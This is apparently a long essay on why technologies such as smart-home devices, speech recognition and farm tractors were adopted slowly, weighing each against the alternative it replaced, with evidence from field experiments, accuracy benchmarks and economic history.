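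The result is this sensitive because each success saves very little and each serious failure costs a lot. If a working command saves *s* seconds and a failed one loses *L* seconds, the system breaks even when the failure rate is:

> *s* ÷ (*s* + *L*)

If each success saves 10 seconds and each failure loses 20 minutes, the break-even failure rate is 10 ÷ 1,210, or 0.8%. A bulb that works 99 times in 100 would therefore waste time overall if every failure lost 20 minutes. Automating the other 16 daily switchings with motion sensors doesn't help much, because each saves only about a second. A single 20-minute fault would cancel the savings from 1,200 switchings, or 75 days' worth.

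The same four commands save 22 hours a year for somebody who needs a full minute to reach the switch and return, and no plausible number of faults would cancel that saving. The estimate also counts only time, while some people buy smart bulbs to do things a wall switch cannot, such as changing the colour of the light or turning on lamps while they are away.

Energy savings add almost nothing to the case for smart lighting. Suppose a smart system turns off a lamp that would otherwise be left on unnecessarily for three hours a day. This saves 66 kilowatt-hours a year with an old 60-watt bulb, worth about $11 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, but only 10 kilowatt-hours, or $1.70, with a 9-watt LED. The smart bulb also uses some of that energy on standby. Most American homes now use mainly LEDs, a cheaper and simpler improvement that has already achieved most of the savings automatic switching could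 offer.

### A free thermostat that saved no energy

Smart thermostats ought to be a better prospect, since heating and cooling use the most energy in American homes. Quaglia reports in the New York Times that manufacturers advertise savings of up to 26% on heating and cooling bills. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates savings of about 8%, or $50 a year.

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments in California that tested such predictions. Recruiters approached people in shopping malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013, and 1,385 households volunteered. All owned their homes and had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. The researchers offered about half of the households, chosen at random, a free smart thermostat with professional installation. The rest kept the thermostat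 they had.

The device let a household schedule temperatures for each day of the week, change them from a phone, and quickly turn down the heating or cooling when the last person left. It also showed how the household's settings compared with those of similar homes. The local utility's meters recorded electricity use every hour and gas use every day for 18 months.

Brandon and colleagues could follow the electricity use of 689 households that were offered the thermostat. Of these, 503 got it, 128 declined it, and 58 had a failed installation, for instance because the device did not suit the heating system. Comparing only the 503 with the control group would have been misleading, since households that go through with an installation may differ from those that do not. The researchers instead scaled up the difference between the two randomly chosen groups to allow for the homes that had no device.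 For example, if a group in which 73% installed the thermostat used 0.73% less energy than the control group, the saving among installers would be about 1%.

Manuals that Californian energy companies use to plan efficiency programmes implied that the thermostats would cut total electricity use by 1.3% and gas use by 4.0% in these homes. Measured electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically significant.

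The gas result is stronger than the electricity result, because it would have been very unlikely if the true saving were 4.0%. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed model also rules out the predicted electricity saving of 1.3%, but the standard error they report is larger than that, at about 1.9% of average use. The electricity data do rule out savings close to the double-digit figures in the advertisements.

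#### Why the predictions failed

The engineering models compare two imaginary households. One has a smart thermostat with an ideal energy-saving schedule and never overrides it. The other keeps an old thermostat at the same temperature day and night. Real people with old thermostats often turn the heating down when they go to bed or leave the house, so these models leave out some of the savings people already get without a smart thermostat. However, the researchers could not see the temperature settings in the control homes, so they could not measure how well those households managed their heating.

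The data on the new thermostats were better, with almost four million records from 372 homes. Most people used the scheduling feature from the day of installation, and typical settings were close to the US Department of Energy's recommendations or saved more energy. But people also manually overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer, which they could now do from bed with a phone.

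Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used about 19% less. The tenth that overrode the schedule most often used about 32% more. Brandon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models would have been right if everyone had behaved as the engineers assumed. They also warn that these comparisons do not show cause and effect, because the experiment did not randomly assign how households used their thermostats. The evidence on overrides is also mixed, since households that seldom overrode their schedules did not use significantly less gas than the control group.

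#### Adoption without the expected effect

The experiment separates non-adoption from adoption without energy savings. The 128 households that declined had volunteered, the thermostat was free, and somebody else would install it, so neither the price nor the work of installation can explain their refusals. The other 503 households adopted the thermostat and used it several times a day, but their energy use did not fall.

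A forecaster could have been mostly right that people would accept free smart thermostats and still wrong to expect lower gas use. Counting devices would not have revealed the mistake. By 2019, 170 American energy companies were subsidising smart thermostats, and they justified the subsidies partly with engineering estimates like the ones that failed in California.

The devices still have some benefit, though. The study measured energy use but not comfort, and someone who warms the bedroom before getting up is more comfortable. The researchers suggest that people may value the devices for helping them cope with more extreme weather rather than for saving energy.

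The experiment is a limited guide to thermostats now on sale. Some newer models use the location of the owner's phone to detect when nobody is home, which the tested model could not do. The homeowners in the sample were interested enough to volunteer, and Brandon and colleagues expect that less interested households would save no more.

A few subsets of the data did show savings. Homes with the smart thermostat used significantly less electricity in the most humid two-fifths of hours, and they used 4.0% less than they otherwise would have on 18 days when the utility asked customers to cut back. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no such effect. The researchers looked at many subsets, by temperature, humidity, hour and price, so a few positive results could have arisen by chance. But a later experiment in Canada makes the saving on the 18 days easier to believe.

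### Following the price of electricity

More than 90% of the Californian households paid a price for electricity that depended on how much they used, not on the time of day. In Ontario, most households pay a higher price in the afternoon than at night. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studies software from the thermostat company Ecobee that cools a house while electricity is cheap and lets the temperature drift up by one to four degrees Fahrenheit while it is expensive.

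The study covered 2,133 households that had owned an Ecobee thermostat for at least a year. In August 2019 Ecobee invited 1,319 of them, chosen at random, to turn on a package of features that included the price feature. Among households that activated it, air conditioners ran for about 44 minutes less between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., a cut of 88%. Discomfort averaged 0.20 to 0.25 degrees and occurred mainly in homes where somebody was in during the day. About two-thirds of the sample got the saving with no loss of comfort.

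Blonz and colleagues found that people in Canada overrode the software on only about 5% of summer afternoons, too rarely to undo the savings. That figure is not directly comparable with California's 1.7 overrides a day, which includes mornings, evenings and winter heating.

The results of the two experiments are compatible because the thermostats competed with different alternatives. In California, the alternative was people adjusting the temperature themselves, which they already did for free. In Ontario, the thermostat had to follow a price that changes several times a day. Each household saved 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, or C$14 to C$19 over the 65 or so weekdays of a summer. Few people would get up to adjust the air conditioning for so little, but software can do it for them.

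Even so, only 367 of the 1,319 households, or 28%, ended up with the price feature running, although around 80% of those invited had accepted the package. To activate the feature, owners had to enter their electricity company and tariff, and many skipped those screens. Blonz and colleagues think most of them did not know the answers. The software was free and the hardware was already installed, but these questions were enough to stop more than half of the households that had signed up.

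Much of the benefit goes to the electricity system rather than the household. The researchers calculate that giving 100,000 Ontario homes such thermostats would cut demand by 8 to 11 megawatts on an average summer afternoon, about a quarter of the output of a small peak-hour power station. An energy company could therefore have good reason to pay for a device that its customers would not buy for the savings alone.

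### Doorbells and vacuum cleaners

In Ireland, security devices have spread faster than energy-saving ones. The share of internet users with connected security devices, such as cameras, alarms and smart doorbells, rose from 17% in 2022 to 30% in 2024, while the share with connected energy management rose from 22% to 28%, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Smart Living in the Home*.

A video doorbell announces visitors no better than an old doorbell, but it also lets owners who are out see and speak to them, and it can record someone taking a parcel. Before, owners had to rely on a neighbour or a note from the courier, if they had anything at all. Visitors still press a button as they always did, so guests don't cause the trouble they do with smart bulbs. If the camera fails, most callers can still knock.

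The robot vacuum cleaner competes with a good machine that 92% of American adults already have, but somebody has to push an ordinary vacuum cleaner. Suppose a weekly clean takes half an hour and the robot saves 20 minutes of it, with the rest spent tidying the floor and emptying the robot. The saving is 17 hours a year, more than four times what the smart bulbs saved before counting failures. If freeing a stuck robot takes ten minutes, the break-even failure rate is 20 ÷ 30, so the robot could get stuck more than half the time and still save its owner work, whereas the bulb had to fail less than once in 120 commands. Vacuuming can also be put off until the evening, while someone in a dark hallway needs light immediately.

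Time saved is evidently only part of why households adopt smart devices. If it were the whole explanation, robot vacuum cleaners should be far more common than smart lights. Pew Research Center's figure for robot vacuums is 13%, 24 years after iRobot introduced the Roomba, while Reviews.org found smart lighting in 24% of households. The two surveys used different questions, so the comparison is loose. A robot vacuum costs hundreds of dollars and cannot climb stairs, while a household can try a smart bulb for the price of a lunch.

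### Standards, privacy and poor products

Many people in the industry say smart homes have spread slowly because devices from different makers would not work together, customers did not trust companies with recordings from their homes, and too many of the products were bad. They do not think customers held back because their old switches were good enough.

Surveys of people without the devices give this account limited support. In a CSO survey of Irish internet users who had none of the home devices, 67% said they had no need for them. Fewer were worried about privacy (26%) or hacking (21%), thought the devices cost too much (15%), or said they would not work with equipment they already had (only 5%). Eurostat also found that lack of need was the most common reason across the EU, though the percentages were lower, with 41% of non-users seeing no need, 9% citing cost and 8% citing privacy.

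"No need" could mean that the wall switch is good enough, or that the person has never seen what the devices can do. Eurostat also counts anyone with a connected television as a user, so its non-users exclude people who have one but see no point in a smart lamp. Most importantly, a survey of people with no devices would miss most of those troubled by incompatibility, because they already own one device and want a second from another maker.

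In October 2022 an industry group that included Amazon, Apple and Google released Matter, a common standard meant to let any certified device work with any of their systems. If incompatibility had been the main obstacle, adoption should have picked up afterwards, but the US figures show no obvious jump. In 2020 about 40 million households had smart speakers and nearly 18 million used them to control something in the home, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. By 2024 EIA's totals were 47 million and 23.4 million, so the share of owners using them this way rose from about 45% to 50% in four years. In Ireland, use of security devices grew sharply in the two years after the launch, but early versions of Matter did not cover cameras or video doorbells, so the standard cannot have caused much of that growth.

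*Smart Home Growth Continues as Matter and AI Drive Ease of Use*, from the market-research firm Parks Associates, describes modest growth in ownership across most types of device. Both new and existing users were buying, and the number of households with ten or more devices was rising. That would fit the Matter standard making it easier to add a second or tenth device without giving most other people a reason to buy a first. The same pattern would appear if enthusiasts simply kept buying, and since there is no comparable market without Matter, these figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. EIA's survey ended about two years after the standard appeared, too soon for many households to have replaced their equipment.

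Poor quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. X10 lost signals, and connected bulbs have dropped off their networks for many years. But how good a product has to be depends on what it replaces, and robot vacuum cleaners have found customers even though they get stuck far more often than one time in 100. A bulb that never failed after the two hours of setup would raise the yearly saving in the estimate above from 92 minutes to 219, or 36 seconds a day.

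## Speech interfaces: accurate recognition against keyboards and touchscreens

People still type most of their messages, even though they speak faster than they type, nearly every phone has a microphone and a free speech recogniser, and machines matched professional transcribers on one well-known test about ten years ago. Radiologists and makers of online video adopted speech recognition when it was much worse than it is now, because their alternatives were slow, expensive or nonexistent.

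### Word error rate and human accuracy

Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "turn off the lamp by the bed" and the system writes "turn of the lamp by bed", it has made two errors in seven words, a rate of 29%.

Word error rate counts every word equally. A system that transcribed "turn off the lamp by the bed" as "turn on the lamp by the bed" would get only one word in seven wrong, but a smart home acting on the transcript would do the opposite of what the speaker wanted. Even at a 5% error rate, about 23% of five-word commands would contain at least one error if errors fell at random.

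In 2005 the best systems got 20–30% of words wrong, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). In 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system had reached human accuracy on recorded telephone calls. They first had to measure human accuracy, because the 4% error rate usually cited in the field rested on a "personal communication". Microsoft already paid a company to transcribe recordings every week, so the researchers added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened to it and corrected the transcript.

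On the Switchboard test, which uses calls between strangers discussing a set topic, the transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong and the machine 5.8%. Both did worse on the CallHome test, which uses calls between friends and relatives, where the transcribers got 11.3% wrong and the machine 11.0%.

Researchers at IBM then repeated the human half of the test with their own transcribers, who got only 5.1% of words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Their paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), concluded that machines could match humans on Switchboard but had not yet done so, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". In August 2017 Microsoft reported a new system with a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's transcribers.

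*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that human transcribers also wrote the reference transcripts used for scoring, so it is hard to say who was right. Other work that Xiong and colleagues cite put the error rate at 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. By 2017, speech recognizers were probably about as accurate as ordinary professional transcribers on Switchboard, and less accurate than the most careful transcribers on informal calls.

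The main comparison of speech recognition systems today is a public leaderboard. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a version with 86 systems and 12 sets of recordings. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, the best systems now have an average error rate of about 4.4%, with around 2% on people reading aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Background noise, slang, overlapping voices and distance from the microphone make recognition worse.

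### Speaking against typing on a phone

In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages*, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) tested a modern speech recogniser against the keyboard people already had. The participants were 48 university students, half of them native speakers of American English and half of Mandarin Chinese, who used an iPhone 6 Plus in a quiet room. Each student copied 50 short phrases on Apple's keyboard, with autocorrect on, and dictated another 50 to Deep Speech 2, a recogniser made by the Chinese company Baidu. They could correct dictation mistakes by voice or keyboard. Two of the five authors worked for Baidu at the time.

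| | English, keyboard | English, speech | Mandarin, keyboard | Mandarin, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 52 | 153 | 43 | 123 |
| Errors made and then fixed | 4.72% | 3.93% | 17.73% | 6.67% |
| Errors left in the final text | 0.35% | 0.55% | 1.22% | 2.06% |

Speech was about 2.9 times as fast as typing in both languages, including time for corrections. When speaking, students made fewer errors along the way but left slightly more in the finished text, perhaps because typists see each word as it appears. They also rated speech as taking less effort.

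Although the ratio is large, speech saved only about four seconds per phrase. An average English phrase had about 28 characters, which takes roughly six seconds to type at the keyboard speed and two seconds to say. Timing began at the first letter or sound, so it excluded the second or two that many students waited before speaking. Someone who sends 30 such messages a day would save at most two minutes.

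### Why people kept typing

Ruan and colleagues chose conditions that suited both methods, and they warned that performance outside the laboratory could be worse. The students in the study copied phrases, so they never had to decide what to write.

Correction costs more in longer texts. Suppose somebody writes 100 words and takes eight seconds to notice and fix each wrong one. In the experiment, the recogniser's uncorrected English drafts came out at 179 words a minute, so speaking 100 words would take 34 seconds. Speech saves time only if the word error rate stays below:

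> (seconds to type 100 words − seconds to speak them) ÷ (100 × seconds per correction)

| Typist | Seconds to type 100 words | Error rate at which speech stops saving time |
|---|---|---|
| Phone user at 41 words a minute, the average in earlier research | 146 | 14% |
| Phone user at 52 words a minute, as in the experiment | 115 | 10% |
| Fast typist on a full keyboard, at 80 words a minute | 75 | 5% |

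A recogniser with a 7% error rate would save both phone users time but slow the fast typist down. Most people also pause when they compose aloud, which lowers the error rate at which dictation becomes slower than typing for all three.

Entering the text is often a small part of the job too. If a share *e* of the time goes on entry, and speech makes entry *r* times as fast, the saving on the whole job is:

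> *e* × (1 − 1/*r*)

Suppose an email takes ten minutes, with two spent typing and the rest spent reading earlier messages, deciding what to say and rewording it. With *e* at 20% and *r* at 2.9, speech saves 13%, or about 80 seconds. Even an instant, error-free recogniser could save at most the two minutes of typing. Speech may also lengthen the other eight minutes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that speaking uses the same mental resources as problem solving, so people find it harder to think while dictating than while typing.

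A keyboard also works in places where speech does not. On a train, noise can interfere with speech recognition, and other passengers can hear a dictated message. Better recognition can reduce the noise problem but does not make dictation private.

Speech recognition was a weaker competitor to the keyboard in the 1990s. Ruan and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people copied text at 13.6 words a minute by speech and 32.5 with a keyboard and mouse. Some tried to correct errors by voice, but the system misrecognised the corrections, which then needed correcting too. In a longer study, seven of eight new users gave up their speech systems within six months. People's continued typing can be attributed to the keyboard's own advantages only from about 2016, once their phones had accurate speech recognition.

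### What people asked Alexa to do

Smart speakers brought speech recognition to rooms where people weren't using keyboards. Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa in 2014 to sell more goods from its shop, according to Futurism's report on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Owners mostly used it to check the time and set alarms. A former senior employee told the newspaper, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer."

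Somebody with dough on their hands is better off setting a timer by voice than on a phone. The spoken reply is a few words long, and mistakes are easy to catch because the device repeats the time aloud. Shopping is easier on a screen, which can show a dozen products at once with their prices, pictures and reviews. Even with perfect recognition, a customer using a voice interface would have to listen to the options one after another. Adults read silently at around 240 words a minute but usually speak at about 150, and a listener can't skim.

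Fortune (2022), citing the Journal, reported that Amazon's devices business lost more than $5 billion a year, and Futurism put the total for 2017 to 2021 at more than $25 billion. The business also sells Kindles, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, so Alexa accounts for only part of the loss. In November 2022, Amazon planned to lay off about 10,000 people, with the largest share coming from the devices division.

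Amazon could lose money on the speakers even if customers liked them. A household that used one as a kitchen timer may have been quite satisfied, but that use earned Amazon almost nothing. The company had forecast that the speakers would become a new way to shop.

*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports unusually detailed figures that Amazon Japan gave in October 2026. Customers there had spoken with Alexa almost 30 billion times in three years. In the latest year, Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions and played over 520 million hours of music. If the three years were alike, smart-home control made up about a quarter of those conversations, or somewhat less if one request often triggered several actions. These figures predate the Japanese launch of Alexa+, the version built on large language models.

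### Replacing a simple assistant with a cleverer one

Amazon announced what became Alexa+ in September 2023 but did not unveil it in detail until February 2025. Fortune (2025) attributes the delay to "structural dysfunction and technological challenges" and to slow responses. For existing customers, the new assistant had to improve on the old Alexa, which was limited but understood a few fixed commands well.

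The new assistants were worse at some of those commands. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, found that Alexa+ failed to run her coffee machine reliably and gave a different explanation almost every time. In *How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, Tuohy (2025) also reports trouble with lights, timers and music. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told her that his research also found newer assistants less reliable, although people enjoyed talking to them more.

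Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech explained to Tuohy why this happens. The old assistants were "template matchers", which looked for a keyword such as "play" and then expected one to three more words, such as the name of a radio station. A language model can interpret almost any phrasing, but its output varies from one attempt to the next. It also has to write a correctly formatted instruction for the device, and it can make mistakes there too. The assistant may therefore fail to make the coffee even when it has recognized every word, whereas in 2016 the hard part was turning sound into words.

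Google used a more limited model for everyday commands and a stronger one for conversation. Its head of home products, Anish Kattukaran, told Gizmodo that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times". Customers had learned to expect that reliability from using light switches and the older assistant.

By mid-2026 Alexa+ had improved. Tuohy (2026), in *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn't ready for it*, gave Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home the same single request covering the lights in two rooms and a thermostat. Alexa+ completed it in under three seconds, while Gemini took ten. Gemini sometimes took about ten seconds even for "Turn on the lights." In November, Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*, described another round of fixes, including one for sleep timers that in rare cases had never started.

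Reviewers disagree about whether Alexa+ is better than the old Alexa. Consumer Reports found that Alexa+ could understand a five-year-old despite his pauses and repeated words, which the old version could not, and its reviewer began talking to his speakers much more often. Martin Thalberg, a German technology writer who had used Alexa for years, switched Alexa+ off after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he complains that Amazon spoiled features that had worked, such as lights, timers and the shopping list. They can both be right, because Alexa+ can understand speech better and still be less dependable for simple tasks.

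Amazon (2026) announced in October that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa experiences and talking to Alexa "two to three times more". The count probably covers much more than use on speakers. The shopping assistant alone had over 400 million users in a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, and Amazon may be including them. Prime members also get Alexa+ free on speakers, on the web and in an app, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. The increase in talking is better evidence of heavy use than the customer count, but Amazon does not separate long conversations from extra commands or from requests that people had to repeat.

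### Where speech had weaker competition

Answering a message by phone or dashboard touchscreen takes a driver's eyes off the road and a hand off the wheel, and many countries forbid holding a phone while driving. A car is noisier than the room in the Stanford experiment, so speech recognition will be worse, but the driver cannot safely type at all. Speaking to a machine still takes some attention from the road, so for many messages it is better to wait until the end of the journey.

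Radiologists adopted speech recognition because it returned the text of a report at once and saved the wages of a transcriptionist. They were already dictating their reports, since they need their eyes on a scan and their hands on the controls. A transcriptionist typed up the recording, and the report often came back for signature hours later or the next day.

Speech recognition replaced transcriptionists in radiology even though it was less accurate. In 2011 Basma and colleagues compared 615 breast-imaging reports and found at least one major error in 23% of those made with speech recognition, against 4% of those typed by transcriptionists. Hospitals accepted the lower accuracy because transcription was slow and because checking the text became the radiologist's job. Anyone who expected hospitals to wait until speech recognition was as accurate as transcriptionists would have predicted adoption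 years too late.

In most other clinics, doctors type their own notes, either during the appointment, which takes attention from the patient, or in the evening. Since about 2023, many clinics have instead tried AI note-takers, which don't require dictation. A microphone records the conversation, a recogniser transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note for the doctor to check.

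Automated note-takers have saved doctors only a modest amount of time so far. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at UCLA, published in 2025, those given one of two products used it in about 30% of visits. Time spent writing notes fell by roughly a tenth with one product and did not clearly change with the other. Doctors still have to read and correct each note and take responsibility for it, which limits the time saved, just as thinking time limits what dictation saves on an email.

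Without automatic captions, most online videos would have had no captions. A human captioner might charge $1.50 for each minute of video. YouTube has said that users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, so captioning all of it at that price would cost about $24 billion a year. Automatic captions with obvious mistakes were still an improvement for most viewers of most videos. They are a poor substitute for professional captioners, who already captioned much of television, and the errors matter more to deaf viewers who depend on every word than to someone watching with the sound off.

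Meetings resemble online video in this respect. Few organisations would pay a typist to record an ordinary weekly meeting, so one participant took notes, which were incomplete and kept that person from joining in fully. A transcript with one word in ten wrong is still useful for finding out who agreed to do what. Many courts have kept human reporters because their record is already very good and a single wrong word can matter.

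### After the words are recognised

Speech recognition spread through radiology even though it was less accurate than transcriptionists, but it did not displace the phone keyboard even when it was about as accurate as professional transcribers. Word error rate cannot explain both outcomes. It matters mainly as a threshold, which depends on how fast and how good the alternative is, who fixes the mistakes, and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

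The best objection is that accuracy still drives adoption, since recognition becomes good enough for more uses as error rates fall. Automatic captions would have been close to useless at the 30% error rates of 2005. But the accuracy a use requires does not rise neatly with its difficulty, and for some uses, such as dictating a private message on a crowded train, even perfect recognition would not be enough.

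Current dictation tools are a useful test because most of their improvement comes after recognition. Products such as Wispr Flow pass the recogniser's text through a language model, which adds punctuation, removes hesitations and applies the speaker's corrections. If someone says "meet me Tuesday, no, sorry, Thursday", the tool can write "meet me Thursday". This is what the speaker wanted, but it leaves out three of the six spoken words, so it has an error rate of 50% when scored against them.

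These tools reduce corrections and some of the later editing, so speech can save time even for a fairly fast typist. They also introduce a new kind of mistake, a fluent sentence that the speaker never said, which is harder to spot than a garbled word. Checking for these sentences may cancel part of the time saved.

Recognition errors matter less in a request to a chatbot than in an email to a colleague. The writer has to fix three wrong words in an email because the colleague might think less of it, but a language model can usually work out the intended words from context. Since the user can leave the errors alone, speaking a long request is faster than typing it at nearly any plausible error rate, provided the user is somewhere private.

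A chatbot's 300-word answer takes two minutes to hear but about 75 seconds to read, and a reader can skip to the useful part. Voice modes, in which the chatbot also speaks, therefore suit people who are walking or cooking. At a desk, it is usually quicker to speak the question and read the answer.

Some devices work without a spoken request. Amazon (2026) sells Bee, a wearable recorder that turns its owner's conversations into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. The company says it deletes the audio after processing. Bee competes with the owner's memory, which is free but often unreliable, so a summary with a few mistakes may well be worth having. The other people in the conversation are also recorded but don't get these benefits.

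## Incumbents that keep changing: horses, tractors and sailing ships

Wall switches and phone keyboards change little from one decade to the next, but farm horses became much cheaper to buy and feed while tractors competed with them. The wages of the people who worked the horses halved in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. Each of these changes could alter a farmer's decision about switching to a tractor, even in a year when the tractor stayed the same.

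### The farm size at which a reaper paid

Before the mechanical reaper, workers cut grain by hand with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a wooden frame that caught the stalks. Obed Hussey patented a horse-drawn reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers bought few of them until the mid-1850s. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the traditional explanation is that farmers started buying reapers in large numbers only after the Crimean War cut off Russian grain and raised the price of wheat.

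In 1966 the economic historian Paul David offered another explanation, that most farms were below the reaper's adoption threshold, which he worked out in acres of grain:

> threshold acreage = yearly cost of a reaper, in days' wages ÷ days of labour saved per acre

David assumed that a reaper lasted ten years and an interest rate of 6%, which makes the yearly cost about 13% of the purchase price. Between 1849 and 1853 a reaper cost 97.6 days of a labourer's wages, so its yearly cost was 12.7 days' wages. It saved 0.273 days of labour per acre, so a farmer needed 46.5 acres of grain to justify buying one. The average Illinois farm had about 25.

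Over the next four years wages rose faster than the price of reapers. A reaper now cost 73.8 days' wages and the threshold fell to 35.1 acres, while the average farm's grain acreage grew to about 30. The gap between them shrank from about 21 acres to 5. Higher wages account for roughly 11 acres of that change and larger grain acreage for the other 5. The calculation assumes the same machine in both periods. The formula does not include the price of wheat, so wartime prices matter only if they lead farmers to plant more.

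The threshold is sensitive to David's assumptions. If a reaper lasted five years instead of ten, its yearly cost would be 23% of the price and the threshold in the mid-1850s would be 62 acres, about twice the average farm's grain acreage. Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that reapers were improving, and that neighbours often owned one jointly or hired its owner to cut their grain. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, examined records of early buyers and found a surprising number of small farmers among them. Farmers had begun sharing reapers through local markets and exchanges, so two neighbours with 20 acres each could pass a 35-acre threshold together. Small firms can justify an AI system in the same way, by sharing its cost.

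David's calculation still explains why a reaper became a better buy. It explains less well which farmers bought one, because the relevant acreage was all the land the machine could cover in a season, whether on one farm or several.

### Why farmers were slow to buy tractors

Tractor adoption is a similar puzzle. After inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought them far more quickly in the later period. American farms had about one million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million by 1960. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that a tractor would have been profitable on Corn Belt farms of over 100 acres in 1929, but only about half of those farms had one. She blamed a shortage of credit.

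In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) tested whether any such obstacle is needed to explain the slow spread of tractors. They modelled American farming from 1910 to 1960, assuming that farmers have perfect information, rent machines by the year, and always choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses, labour and land. Renting removes the farm-size threshold because a small farm can rent part of a tractor's time.

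They then gave the model historical data on tractor and horse prices, wages, operating costs and interest rates. They measured tractor quality by estimating how much buyers paid for each feature, using the sale prices and features of almost every tractor model made between 1919 and 1955. By this measure the average tractor more than doubled in quality between 1920 and 1955. Its price stayed fairly flat because manufacturing was also becoming cheaper.

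Wages matter because horses take more labour than tractors. Suppose a year's work takes 1,000 hours with horses and 600 with a tractor, and the tractor's other costs are $100 a year higher. At 20 cents an hour the tractor saves $80 in labour, so the farmer is better off keeping the horses. At 40 cents it saves $160, so the farmer is better off switching. The break-even wage is 25 cents, so a rise in wages alone could make the tractor worth buying. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) applies the same logic to countries, since a machine that costs the same everywhere may pay only where wages are high enough.

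After inflation, American farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. With these figures, Manuelli and Seshadri's model closely reproduced the S-shaped growth in tractor numbers. They then reran it, holding one input at a time at its 1910 level.

| Input held at its 1910 level | Effect on the number of tractors in the model |
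|---|---|
| Wages | About 30% too few by the late 1950s |
| Tractor quality | Far too few in every decade, especially after 1940 |
| Price of horses | Hardly any change |

Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. Tractors were much worse in 1920 than in 1960, and horses were a reasonable choice while labour was cheap.

The model's close fit is weaker evidence than it appears because some of its parameters were chosen to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and others were estimated from the same 50 years of data. The real test is therefore the path between those dates. The model also predicts a much steeper fall in horse numbers after 1940 than occurred. It shows that ordinary cost comparison is enough to explain the pace of adoption, but it cannot rule out that some farmers also lacked credit or were reluctant to give up their horses.

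### A tractor that could not weed the corn

That model measures quality with a single number for the whole country. Gross (2017) argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that this hides the main reason for the delay, which is that the early tractor worked well for wheat farmers but poorly for corn farmers.

Corn grows in rows, and farmers had to go between the rows several times as the plants grew to clear the weeds, a job called cultivating. The early tractors crushed the crop because they sat low and were "fixed-tread", meaning that the distance between their wheels could not be adjusted. Gross worked out from serial numbers that fixed-tread models were 96% of the tractors the four main manufacturers made from 1917 to 1928, and 91% of those made through 1932. According to a 1922 study he cites, such a tractor could do 77% of the field operations in growing ordinary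 grains but only 38% in row crops.

The 1922 study also explains why doing 38% of the work was worth so little. A corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor could not do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm, so the tractor might replace one or two animals, or none. A horse also costs money even when idle, since it eats about three acres' worth of crops a year. If keeping a horse costs $100 a year, a tractor that replaces one of six saves $100 and a tractor that replaces all six saves $600, so most of the saving comes from automating the last few tasks.

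International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment, solved the problem with the Farmall, which went on general sale in 1925. It sat high, and its owner could adjust the spacing of its wheels to suit the rows. The company's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and only a special fund set aside by the company's president kept it going. Ford, then the largest tractor maker, had no such project.

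If the early tractor's limits were holding back corn farmers, farmers in wheat country should have adopted it before those in corn country. Gross found this pattern across about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of a county's farmland planted with wheat went with an extra 0.4 points of growth in the share of farms with a tractor, while the share planted with corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. These results held when Gross allowed for farm size, spending on labour, mortgage debt, distance from dealers and government relief. In the 1940 census, which recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor, farms in wheat counties were more likely to have one from before 1930, and farms in corn counties one from after 1935.

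Gross also checked whether the mechanical corn harvester, which needed a tractor to pull it, could have caused the surge. It spread too slowly, since only about 10% of Iowa farms had one in 1940, when 55% had a tractor. The credit explanation is also weak, because about 80% of Midwestern farms owned a car before 1930 and only 25% owned a tractor.

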